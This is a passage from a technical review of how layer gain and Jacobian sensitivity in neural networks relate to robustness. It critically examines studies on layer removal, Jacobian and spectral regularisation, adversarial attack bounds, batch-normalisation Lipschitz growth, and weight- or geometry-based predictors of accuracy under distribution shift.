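Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the removed layers by multiplying its update by a factor α. At α = 1 the model is unchanged, and at α = 0 the layer is gone. They measured the mathematics model's accuracy on MMLU:

| α | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

The paper describes the trend as essentially monotonic with no reversals, but accuracy dipped at 0.6. The intact model's score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, so most of the individual steps are too small to interpret. The total gain of 2.2 points is larger than this variation, and half of the gain came in the final step from 0.2 to 0.

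The search had already chosen this layer, so the score at α = 0 was likely to be good. The intermediate points, where the layer still runs but its update is smaller, are new evidence that the size of the update matters and that the benefit doesn't depend on removing the layer altogether.

But the experiment scales the whole update, so it weakens the average update b and the response K by the same factor. A layer that added a fixed harmful vector to every activation and had no effect on perturbations could produce the same curve. Scaling the two parts separately would show which one matters.

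### Undoing a layer with a matrix

The other intervention keeps the layer and tries to cancel its effect. For layer 23 of the mathematics model, Sharma and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts the layer's output y from its input x. They inserted its inverse W⁻¹ after the layer, so that later layers received W⁻¹y, which is approximately x. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, the full model scored 36.0%, the model without layer 23 scored 37.8%, and the model with the inverse inserted scored 37.5%. Replacing the inverse with a random rotation or a random triangular matrix reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing.

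Applying the inverse of W should give nearly the same result as deleting the layer whenever W fits well, because later layers receive approximately x either way. This would hold for any invertible layer, even one that damps its inputs. If W halves every vector, its inverse doubles them and recovers x. The similar scores therefore show that the linear fit captured most of what mattered for these answers, but not that the layer's gain was harmful.

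The random matrices are also weak controls. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions makes an activation nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so later layers can no longer use the information in it. Any method that preserves most of the activation would outperform this control. A better control would add a random vector of the same length as the change the inverse makes, W⁻¹y − y.

Restoring the activations' length also seems a poor explanation for the recovery. Across the inserted matrices, activations ended up 1.04 to 1.14 times as long as before layer 23. Layer 23 isn't among the removed layers that the paper lists, but two that are, layers 21 and 25, had median norm gains of 1.08 and 1.09. If layer 23 is similar, the inverse recovered the accuracy without restoring the activations' length.

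The difference is small in any case. MMLU's standard test has 270 high-school mathematics questions, so 1.8 points would be about five questions.

A modified version could test whether the gain causes the errors. Any invertible matrix can be written as W = QP, where P stretches vectors along perpendicular directions and Q only rotates or reflects them. Inserting QP⁻¹Qᵀ after the layer would give approximately Qx, which removes the stretching. Inserting Qᵀ instead would give approximately Px, which removes the rotation. If the gain is the cause, the first matrix should recover the accuracy and the second should not. The fit needs an intercept so that the average update doesn't appear in W as a false stretch.

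### Reading predictions from an earlier layer

Another way to avoid harmful late layers is to classify from an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained image networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. They used a validation set from the shifted distribution to choose the best layer, then compared its classifier with a new one trained on the last hidden layer.

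The gains were largest where the training data contained a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a network can learn to classify the bird by its background. The researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst group of images, such as waterbirds on land. When they trained the classifiers only on ID data, moving to an earlier layer raised this accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

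Gains were smaller on other shifts, at 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, about 2 points on silhouettes and on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and less than 1 point on two harder ImageNet variants. When the classifier was trained on plenty of labelled OOD images, an earlier layer had almost no advantage over the last one on Waterbirds (94.0% against 93.9%). The last hidden layer still contained the useful information, but a classifier trained on ID data didn't rely on it.

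To see why earlier layers did better, Uselis and Oh compared distances between activations at each layer. Their sensitivity score for a group of images is

|1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|,

where D is the mean squared distance between pairs of activations. The score is 0 if test images lie as far from the training images as the training images lie from each other. Doubling the length of every activation leaves it unchanged, so unlike raw distances it can't rise merely because activations grow with depth.

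For the rare groups in CelebA, the score was much lower at the intermediate layers than at the last one. This fits the idea that late layers exaggerate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. However, the score measures how far apart groups of images are, not how a layer responds to a small change. The late layers may also have learned to separate the groups because this helped in training.

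Early classifiers also reduce the compute per prediction, because the later layers don't have to run. Their main drawback is that, like TALE, they need labelled validation data from the shifted distribution.

### Penalising the Jacobian during training

Researchers can also control gain during training. The usual Jacobian penalty adds λ‖J‖_F² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. Since ‖J‖_F² is proportional to the square of the average gain, the penalty pushes the network to respond less to random perturbations. Penalising the Jacobian of the whole network requires differentiating through a derivative, which makes each training step considerably slower.

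Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately, using

λ · (1/L) Σ_ℓ Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²,

where L is the number of layers, W_i is row i of a layer's weight matrix, and φ′(z_i) is the activation function's slope at that unit. A plain layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix with each row multiplied by this slope, so the inner sum is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. Computing it takes only the values from an ordinary forward pass.

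Penalising each layer's Jacobian separately may not make a ReLU network less sensitive, because the network can lower the penalty by redistributing gain between its layers without changing its output. Suppose two successive layers have Jacobians with Frobenius norms of 4 and 1, so the squares add up to 17. Halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the second layer's weights lowers the sum to 4 + 4 = 8, but leaves the network's function and sensitivity unchanged.

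Martnishn compared DREG with other methods in 960 training runs, using networks with two or three hidden layers:

| Method | Accuracy on "clean" datasets | Accuracy on "messy" datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77.39% | 74.42% |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 77.56% | 74.86% |
| Spectral normalisation | 77.11% | 75.30% |
| DREG | 77.61% | 75.19% |

DREG's advantage over no regularisation was statistically significant, but its advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation were not. The fall between the "clean" and "messy" columns doesn't measure robustness because they use different datasets: the clean column includes film reviews and wine ratings, and the messy column includes Yelp reviews and income data. One of the messy datasets was MNIST with 40% of its training labels corrupted, which tests tolerance of wrong labels, not of unfamiliar images. Martnishn cautions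 against extending the results to natural shifts or adversarial attacks.

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. In simulated physics tasks, models trained with a Jacobian penalty did better than ordinary ones on perturbed images and under most changes to the simulation's dynamics. They also converged faster.

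### Spectral normalisation and the cost of a uniform limit

Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, typically by dividing the matrix by an estimate of that value from power iteration. The estimate usually takes one extra step per training update, which adds little compute. If the limit is 1 and the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, as with ReLU, no plain layer can enlarge a perturbation at any input. A Jacobian penalty acts only at the training inputs, so the gain can stay high on shifted inputs. Because the limit from spectral normalisation holds for all inputs, it is also useful for robustness guarantees.

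Spectral normalisation has the drawback of limiting gain in useful directions as well as harmful ones. In Martnishn's comparison, it had the lowest accuracy on the clean datasets, 0.28 points below no regularisation, and the highest on the messy ones, 0.88 points above no regularisation.

Uniform Jacobian penalties have the same problem. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) tested two changes to the training of image generators. A random penalty that damped all directions weakened useful ones, and when it was too strong, the images were worse than those from ordinary training. A second term, which strengthened the directions that helped to reconstruct clean images, improved the results up to a point. Combining the two terms worked best. The experiments didn't involve shifted data, but they show that some directions need more gain.

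### Reducing sensitivity along chosen directions

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) limits the classifier's sensitivity only along directions suspected of carrying a misleading pattern. Its method, SITAR, trains the classifier together with an encoder that describes each image by a list of numbers z. Ideally, each number z_i describes one property, such as colour. SITAR calculates v_i, the absolute correlation between z_i and the class label, then adds random noise of size αv_i to z_i and penalises any change in the classifier's output f.

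For small noise, the output changes by about JΔz, where J is the classifier's Jacobian and Δz is the noise. The average squared change is then

E‖f(z + Δz) − f(z)‖² ≈ α² Σ_i v_i² ‖J_i‖²,

where J_i is column i of J, the classifier's sensitivity to number i. Suppose the classifier's score is 2z₁ + z₂, with correlations of 0.9 for z₁ and 0.3 for z₂. The penalty is α²(0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 1) = 3.33α², and 97% of it comes from z₁.

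The method requires no labels for the misleading pattern and can work even if every training image contains that pattern. Pal and colleagues report state-of-the-art OOD accuracy on standard benchmarks of this kind. The main assumption is that misleading properties correlate with the label more strongly than useful ones do. If a useful property has the stronger correlation, the method reduces sensitivity to that property instead. Pal and colleagues say that accuracy doesn't drop when the data contain no misleading pattern, because the penalty weakens the classifier's response without deleting the information. The method also requires training the encoder and running the classifier a second time on the noisy z.

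### Perturbing hidden activations during training

Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, instead trains a network to cope with harmful changes to its activations. At a chosen layer, the method finds a perturbation δ for each class that increases the loss as much as possible, subject to a limit ε on its length. It then trains the network on the perturbed activations. When the goal is to generalise to new domains, the loss for each class is

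max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_i ℓ(g(a_i + δ), c),

where a_i is the activation for image i, c is its class, g is the rest of the network and ℓ is the classification loss. For small ε, the increase in the loss is approximately ε times the length of the sum of the images' gradients with respect to their activations. The method therefore discourages sensitivity along directions that raise the loss for the class as a whole. If two images have equal and opposite gradients, they cancel and contribute nothing.

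The search for δ takes three extra passes through the layers after the chosen one. This added about 18% to the training time of a 110-layer residual network, or 12% for a version that searched fewer directions. Li also allows smaller perturbations in early layers, because more layers can amplify them before they reach the output.

To measure performance on shifted data, Li used four collections of images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out:

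| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 46.2% |
| Manifold Mixup (blending two images' activations) | 86.5% | 77.9% | 67.5% | 47.1% |
| SWAD (averaging weights during training) | 87.2% | 78.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Li's method | 87.8% | 79.1% | 69.5% | 49.0% |

Accuracy improved by 1.8 to 3.0 points over ordinary training, but by only 0.6 to 0.8 over SWAD. The figures are averages of three runs with no reported spread, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Li reports accuracy but not the layers' gain before and after training, so it is unclear whether the network became less sensitive to harmful perturbations or benefited from seeing more varied activations, as it would from ordinary data augmentation. Measuring the gain along δ and along random directions in both networks, on the held-out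 domain, would help distinguish these explanations.

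## What a measured gain does and does not say about robustness

A robust network keeps its accuracy when its inputs change, whether through an attack, random noise or a natural shift. A gain measured at one input gives a useful estimate of robustness to small attacks and, under a stronger assumption, to noise, but it is much less useful for natural shifts.

### How far an input is from a different answer

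A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. For a small perturbation d,

m(x + d) ≈ m(x) + g · d,

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The perturbation that lowers the margin fastest points directly against g, and each unit of its length lowers the margin by ‖g‖. The margin therefore reaches zero at a distance of about

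m(x) / ‖g‖.

With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the estimate is 0.5.

The calculation has to cover every class, because the class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest one. If another class trails the top class by 3 but the gradient of that difference has norm 10, the linearised distance to its boundary is 0.3.

Gain alone doesn't determine how far an input must move before the network's answer changes. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the worst-case gain and the margin by 10, so the answers and these distances stay the same. Comparing the gains of two networks is therefore informative only alongside their margins.

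Image attacks often limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. The estimate is then the margin divided by the sum of the absolute entries of g. If a gradient of norm 4 is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, that sum is about 1,552, and a change of 0.0013 per number is enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

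### Random noise and natural shifts

Suppose the noise adds an independent normal value with standard deviation s to each input. To first order, the margin changes by a normal amount with standard deviation s‖g‖, so the probability of a wrong answer against one rival class is

Φ(−m / (s‖g‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the same margin and gradient, s = 0.25 puts zero two standard deviations away, and about 2.3% of noisy copies get the wrong answer. In the colour image, this noise has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the distance an attacker needs. Most of that length lies in directions that don't affect the margin.

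The noise formula assumes that the margin is linear over a distance of 97, which few deep networks are likely to satisfy. The formula is best used as a check for nonlinearity. If the measured error rate under noise is far above the predicted one, the network's response must be nonlinear at that scale.

A natural shift has no small d to put into either formula, because a slide from a new hospital has no matching slide from an old one and the typical difference between the two sets is large. Low sensitivity also doesn't help if the network relies on the wrong property. Suppose one classifier identifies birds by their shape, with a gradient norm of 4, and another by the background, with a gradient norm of 1. If their margins are equal, then to first order it takes a perturbation four times as large to change the second classifier's prediction, but that classifier will still misclassify waterbirds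 photographed on land.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The estimate of 0.5 depends on the gradient at a single point. A Lipschitz constant K for the scores, valid for all inputs, gives a guarantee instead. If f(x) is the vector of scores, then

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖d‖.

The difference between two scores is the product of f with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so a perturbation of length ‖d‖ can change the difference by at most √2 K‖d‖. The answer cannot change as long as

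‖d‖ < m(x) / (√2 K).

With a margin of 2 and K = 100, the guaranteed distance is 2/141.4, or about 0.014. This is 35 times smaller than the estimate because K must be at least as large as the gain at every point in the input space, including points far from the image. The product of the weight matrices' worst-case gains is a valid K for a plain ReLU network, but it is often far larger than necessary.

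### Why an attack test is still needed

The gradient at x holds only until the input leaves its linear region. Take a ReLU network whose margin is 2 at x and falls with slope 4 along the steepest direction:

| What happens along that direction | Estimate from the gradient | Guarantee with K = 100 | Distance at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slope stays at 4 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
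| The slope rises to 100 after a distance of 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| The slope falls to 1 after a distance of 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 1.4 |

The margin and gradient measured at x are the same in all three cases, as are the estimate and the guarantee. The estimate is about seven times too large in the second case and almost three times too small in the third. The guarantee holds in all three cases, but in the third it is only about 1/100 of the true distance along that direction.

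An attack test searches directly for a harmful perturbation. A common method takes many small steps that reduce the margin, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the allowed length. It repeats this from several random starting points. A successful attack of length 0.07 proves that the nearest error is at most 0.07 away, but a failed attack doesn't rule out an error within the allowed length, because a better search might have found one. The guarantee and the shortest successful attack give lower and upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

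### Gradient masking and training for local linearity

A weak attack that follows the gradient can also fail on a network that is easy to fool. This can happen when the margin is almost flat around x but drops steeply a short distance away, because the gradient at x then gives the first step little guidance. Researchers call this gradient masking. Training against single-step gradient attacks can produce it by accident, since the network can lower its loss by making that step ineffective.

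In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a major machine-learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on gradients of this kind. Their attacks, designed to get around the problem, broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

One response was to train networks so that the gradient describes a whole neighbourhood. Let ℓ be the loss, and let γ be the largest error of its linear approximation within a distance ε of x:

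γ = max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − d · ∇ℓ(x)|.

Rearranging gives

ℓ(x + d) ≤ ℓ(x) + |d · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

If γ is small, the gradient at x limits how much any perturbation within ε can increase the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues added both γ and the gradient term to the training loss in 2019. People usually estimate γ with a short search, which can underestimate it, so the loss may rise by more than the computed limit.

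A small γ makes the first-order distance accurate, but it doesn't make the distance large. A linear classifier has γ = 0 for its margin and can still be very easy to attack, so the 2019 method also penalises the gradient term. By contrast, the Jacobian penalties described earlier lower the gradient at the training inputs but don't control how fast it changes nearby.

Later work used local linearity to repair cheap adversarial training. Training against single-step attacks can collapse suddenly, with accuracy against stronger attacks falling to almost zero while accuracy against the single step stays high. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion countered this by penalising the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point nearby. Their penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which slows training considerably. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided that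 step by comparing losses at three points on a line. If a and b are two points near x and c lies a fraction t of the way from a to b, the penalty is

[ℓ(c) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b)]²,

which is zero when the loss is linear between a and b.

### Batch normalisation and exponential growth

Limiting the gain of every weight matrix doesn't always limit the gain of the network. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of examples. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that such a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, with all its singular values equal to 1.

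The basic model leaves out activation functions. A matrix X holds one example per row and one feature per column. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W and then divides each column of the result by its length. For any depth M, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at least C e^(aM), where C and a are positive and don't depend on M. The result extends to normalisation that also subtracts each column's mean, to networks with ReLU units, and to sensitivity to changes in the weights.

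A network with two features and two examples is enough to see the growth. Let Y have two identical columns of length 1, so its rank is one. Let X be almost the same, but with a tiny angle φ between its columns, so its rank is two. Every layer rotates by 30 degrees, which replaces the columns u₁ and u₂ with

0.866u₁ + 0.5u₂ and −0.5u₁ + 0.866u₂.

In Y, both new columns are positive multiples of the same vector, with lengths 1.366 and 0.366, so normalising them to length 1 makes them identical again. In X, the small difference between the columns remains in the short second column, and dividing by 0.366 enlarges it. The tangent of the angle between the columns exactly doubles at every layer.

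If φ starts at 10⁻⁶ radians, the two inputs are about 7 × 10⁻⁷ apart. After 20 layers, the columns of X are 46 degrees apart while those of Y are still identical, and the outputs differ by at least 0.57. The network has made the difference more than 800,000 times larger. With a Lipschitz constant that large, a margin of 2 would guarantee an unchanged prediction only within less than 2 millionths of the input.

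The general proof uses the same rank separation. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and rescaling columns can't raise the rank of Y, so the output for Y stays rank-deficient at every depth. The weights spread out the columns of X until the output for X is far from any rank-deficient matrix.

The growth appears in the layers' Jacobians but not in their weight matrices. In the example, a Jacobian that includes the normalisation step would have a worst-case gain well above 1 at Y. An audit of a normalised network should therefore measure each layer together with its normalisation. Spectral normalisation bounds the gain of each layer in a plain ReLU network by 1, but that bound doesn't cover batch normalisation.

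### From a large constant to a wrong answer

A very large Lipschitz constant needn't mean that any answer changes, because the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs could still fall in the same class. Soleymani and colleagues ensure that the class does change in their construction by adding a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The margin of the clean, rank-deficient input then stays above a fixed value at any depth, while its distance to a misclassified input shrinks exponentially with depth. In the two-feature example, the margin would be at least 0.28, and a perturbation of length about 7 × 10⁻⁷ would cause misclassification.

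The construction chooses the weights and the classifier to cause this failure, so it proves that the failure is possible, but not that training produces it. The researchers also built a two-feature network, searching over rotation angles at each layer for weights that produce the growth, and tested how common the growth is within that network. The special pair of inputs and randomly rotated copies of it separated exponentially, but for random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile of the growth stayed nearly flat as depth increased.

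The two-feature example explains the flat curves. If the columns of X start 60 degrees apart, the next layer shrinks a small change in that angle to about 0.62 times its original size. A perturbation grows only if the input is close to rank-deficient and the perturbation moves it off the low-rank set. Random matrices are rarely that close to rank-deficient, so testing this network with random inputs and random noise would not reveal a problem.

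Deployed networks usually normalise with averages stored during training instead of statistics from the current batch. The mechanism can still operate, because a feature that hardly varied in training has a small stored scale, and dividing by it enlarges any new variation. The theorem concerns batch normalisation, and its proof doesn't automatically extend to the normalisation in language models, which rescales each token's vector separately.

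### Noise inside and outside an image's own subspace

The theory suggests that noise should do more harm if it adds directions that an image lacks. Soleymani and colleagues tested this by treating each image as a matrix of pixels. Most of the energy of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image lies in the first few of its 32 singular components. They scaled four kinds of noise to the same total energy before clipping the pixels to the valid range:

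| Noise | How it changes the image | Effect on the image's rank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | An independent random value at every pixel | Large increase |
| Column noise | One random vector repeated across the image | Little change, or a decrease |
| Row noise | The same in the other direction | Little change, or a decrease |
| Singular-value noise | Random changes to the singular values only | Much smaller increase than pixel noise |

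In a ResNet56, a 56-layer residual network with batch normalisation, already trained to classify CIFAR-10, singular-value noise did substantially less damage than the other three kinds. Small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing gave broadly the same result. In one example, singular-value noise made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8 to a person, but the network still confidently classified it as a 5. Barely visible pixel noise led to a wrong answer.

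These results fit the theory only in part. Row and column noise hardly raise the rank measures, yet they harmed the ResNet56 far more than singular-value noise did. Whether noise leaves the image's own subspace therefore predicts the harm better than how much it raises the image's rank. The theorem also concerns a different matrix, with one row per example and one column per feature. The experiment's matrix is a single image, and a low-rank image doesn't imply a low-rank batch of activations.

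The best evidence that batch normalisation matters comes from comparing matched networks with and without it on images of digits and clothing. Accuracy in the networks with it often stayed high at low noise and then fell sharply beyond a moderate level, while accuracy in those without it usually declined gradually. The contrast was clearest on the digits. However, the comparison tested only random noise on two simple datasets, and did not include a search for worst-case perturbations or any natural shift.

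### Predicting natural shift from the weights

If gain and rank determined accuracy under natural shift, statistics of a network's weight matrices should predict which models are robust. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested statistics computed from the weights alone, using 116 pretrained models for images, text, speech, proteins, genomes and other data. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its activations with familiar data, and measured how far accuracy dropped on shifted data.

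They then calculated rank correlations between a weight statistic and the accuracy drop, with the models grouped in different ways. The table gives the mean absolute correlation across groups:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Mean absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 1 | 0.245 |
| By training objective | 4 | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 8 | 0.745 |
| By architecture and training objective | 15 | 0.824 |
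| The same 15 groups, using only the number of parameters | 15 | 0.686 |

The direction of the relationship also changes between groups of models. Among ten English text models of the BERT type, a higher average stable rank of the weight matrices went with a larger drop (correlation 0.81). Among eleven protein models, also trained to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, it went with a smaller drop (correlation −0.89). So we can't tell from a high stable rank alone whether a model is robust.

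The within-group correlations are high partly because Bae and colleagues chose the best statistic and its direction for each group using the same accuracy drops it was meant to predict. They chose seven different statistics across the 15 groups, and four groups contain only five models. With five models, a statistic unrelated to robustness reaches a rank correlation of 0.8 or more, in either direction, 13% of the time. With seven independent statistics, at least one would do so about 63% of the time. The real statistics aren't independent, and the researchers used theory to narrow the candidates, so the true figure should be lower. They acknowledge that their p-values don't correct for this selection.

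The paper reports perfect correlations for the Mamba-2 and RWKV language models, each with a two-sided p-value of 0.008. That is actually the one-sided value, since one particular order of five models has a probability of 1/120. The two-sided value is 0.017, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The leave-one-out procedure doesn't correct for choosing the statistic, because the statistic is already fixed when the procedure drops each model in turn and recalculates the correlation among the rest.

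The exclusions also favour the result. The researchers left out four models (one text, two protein and one genomic) because they broke the pattern in their groups. Parameter count matched or beat the chosen statistic in six of the 15 groups. The researchers tested the five groups of image models, 33 models in all, on ImageNet photographs with strong Gaussian noise, which measures robustness to noise rather than to natural shift.

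The researchers ran one stronger test by recording predictions for new model families before measuring their accuracy drops. The predicted direction was right in all three completed cases. Two of these compared only two models each, and the larger model was more robust in both, which a rule based on size could also have predicted. The third covered 11 models of brain recordings and gave a correlation of 0.82. However, it used a statistic that none of the 15 original groups had used, and the 11 models don't include LUNA-base, which contradicted the prediction.

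### A smaller drop with lower accuracy

Bae and colleagues also tried to improve robustness by changing the activations. They kept only the 64 strongest singular directions of the activation matrix in 22 language models. The accuracy drop under shift shrank by 24%, and the models retained 87.5% of their accuracy on familiar data.

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy on shifted data. For a model that scores 80% on familiar data and 60% on shifted data, applying both average changes lowers the familiar score by 12.5%, to 70%, and shrinks the drop by 24%, from 20 points to 15.2. The shifted score therefore falls to 54.8%. In general, the new shifted score is 0.115S + 0.76T, where S and T are the old familiar and shifted scores, so it improves only if T was less than about 48% of S.

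In another experiment, the researchers modified the four layers that the chosen statistic ranked as most fragile. In nine of ten language models, this reduced the drop more than modifying random layers did, so the statistic seems to identify layers that matter. According to the theory behind the work, more concentrated activations cause a smaller drop. But in the two cases where the researchers measured concentration after the modification, the drop shrank while the activations became less concentrated.

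### Predicting transfer from the shape of familiar classes

A network's activations on familiar images may predict more than its weights do. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and weight decay. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise new classes, mainly those of CIFAR-100.

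Each familiar class forms a cloud of activation vectors in the last hidden layer. To measure the clouds' shape, the method projects them onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions N in which a linear classifier can still separate them at least half the time. The theory behind it gives

N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds, R their spread relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and Ψ the "utility", which is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate.

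Higher effective dimension went with better accuracy on the new classes. A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations for five architectures:

| Architecture | Effective dimension on familiar data | Accuracy on familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

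One sentence on the poster states the relationship backwards, but the poster's correlations agree with the paper. The interpretation is that a network that compresses each class too far discards information needed for new classes.

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, offers some ImageNet models with an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues then tested the rule on these models, choosing whichever set had the higher effective dimension and utility. They report that the rule picked the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons on nine new datasets (73.0%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so in 37.2%.

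The two percentages don't seem to cover the same comparisons. The 37.22% figure equals 67 out of 180, which would be all 20 architectures on nine datasets, and no whole number out of 126 gives it. The 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures, although the text mentions 15. The poster includes the fifteenth, on which the rule was right five times out of nine, and this lowers the rule's overall accuracy to 71.9%.

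The simple rule of always choosing the older weights explains most of the method's success. That rule would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67.5%), and the method itself favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its remaining seven correct answers all come from Wide ResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to a single family, RegNet. On the three vision transformers, the simple rule was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

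The result also didn't extend to corrupted images. When the classes stayed the same but the images had noise, altered brightness or other damage, accuracy on clean test images was usually the best predictor, and effective dimension lost its advantage.

Spreading activations over more directions could help with one shift and hurt with another, which may be why the theorem of Bae and colleagues appears to conflict with these results. The theorem links more spread-out activations to a larger accuracy drop when the shift is random noise added to the activations and the classes stay the same. A classifier that relies on many weak directions is more exposed to that noise. When the task is to learn new classes, however, a direction that contributes little to the old classes may separate the new ones.

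Neither study measured how strongly a layer amplifies a perturbation at a given input. A direct test would measure average and worst-case gain on familiar inputs in many trained models. It would specify in advance which gain statistic to use and whether a higher value should predict higher or lower accuracy on natural shifts, then check whether that statistic predicts this accuracy better than model size and accuracy on familiar inputs do. The test should report accuracy on the shifted data as well as the drop from familiar data, and include the models that don't fit the pattern.
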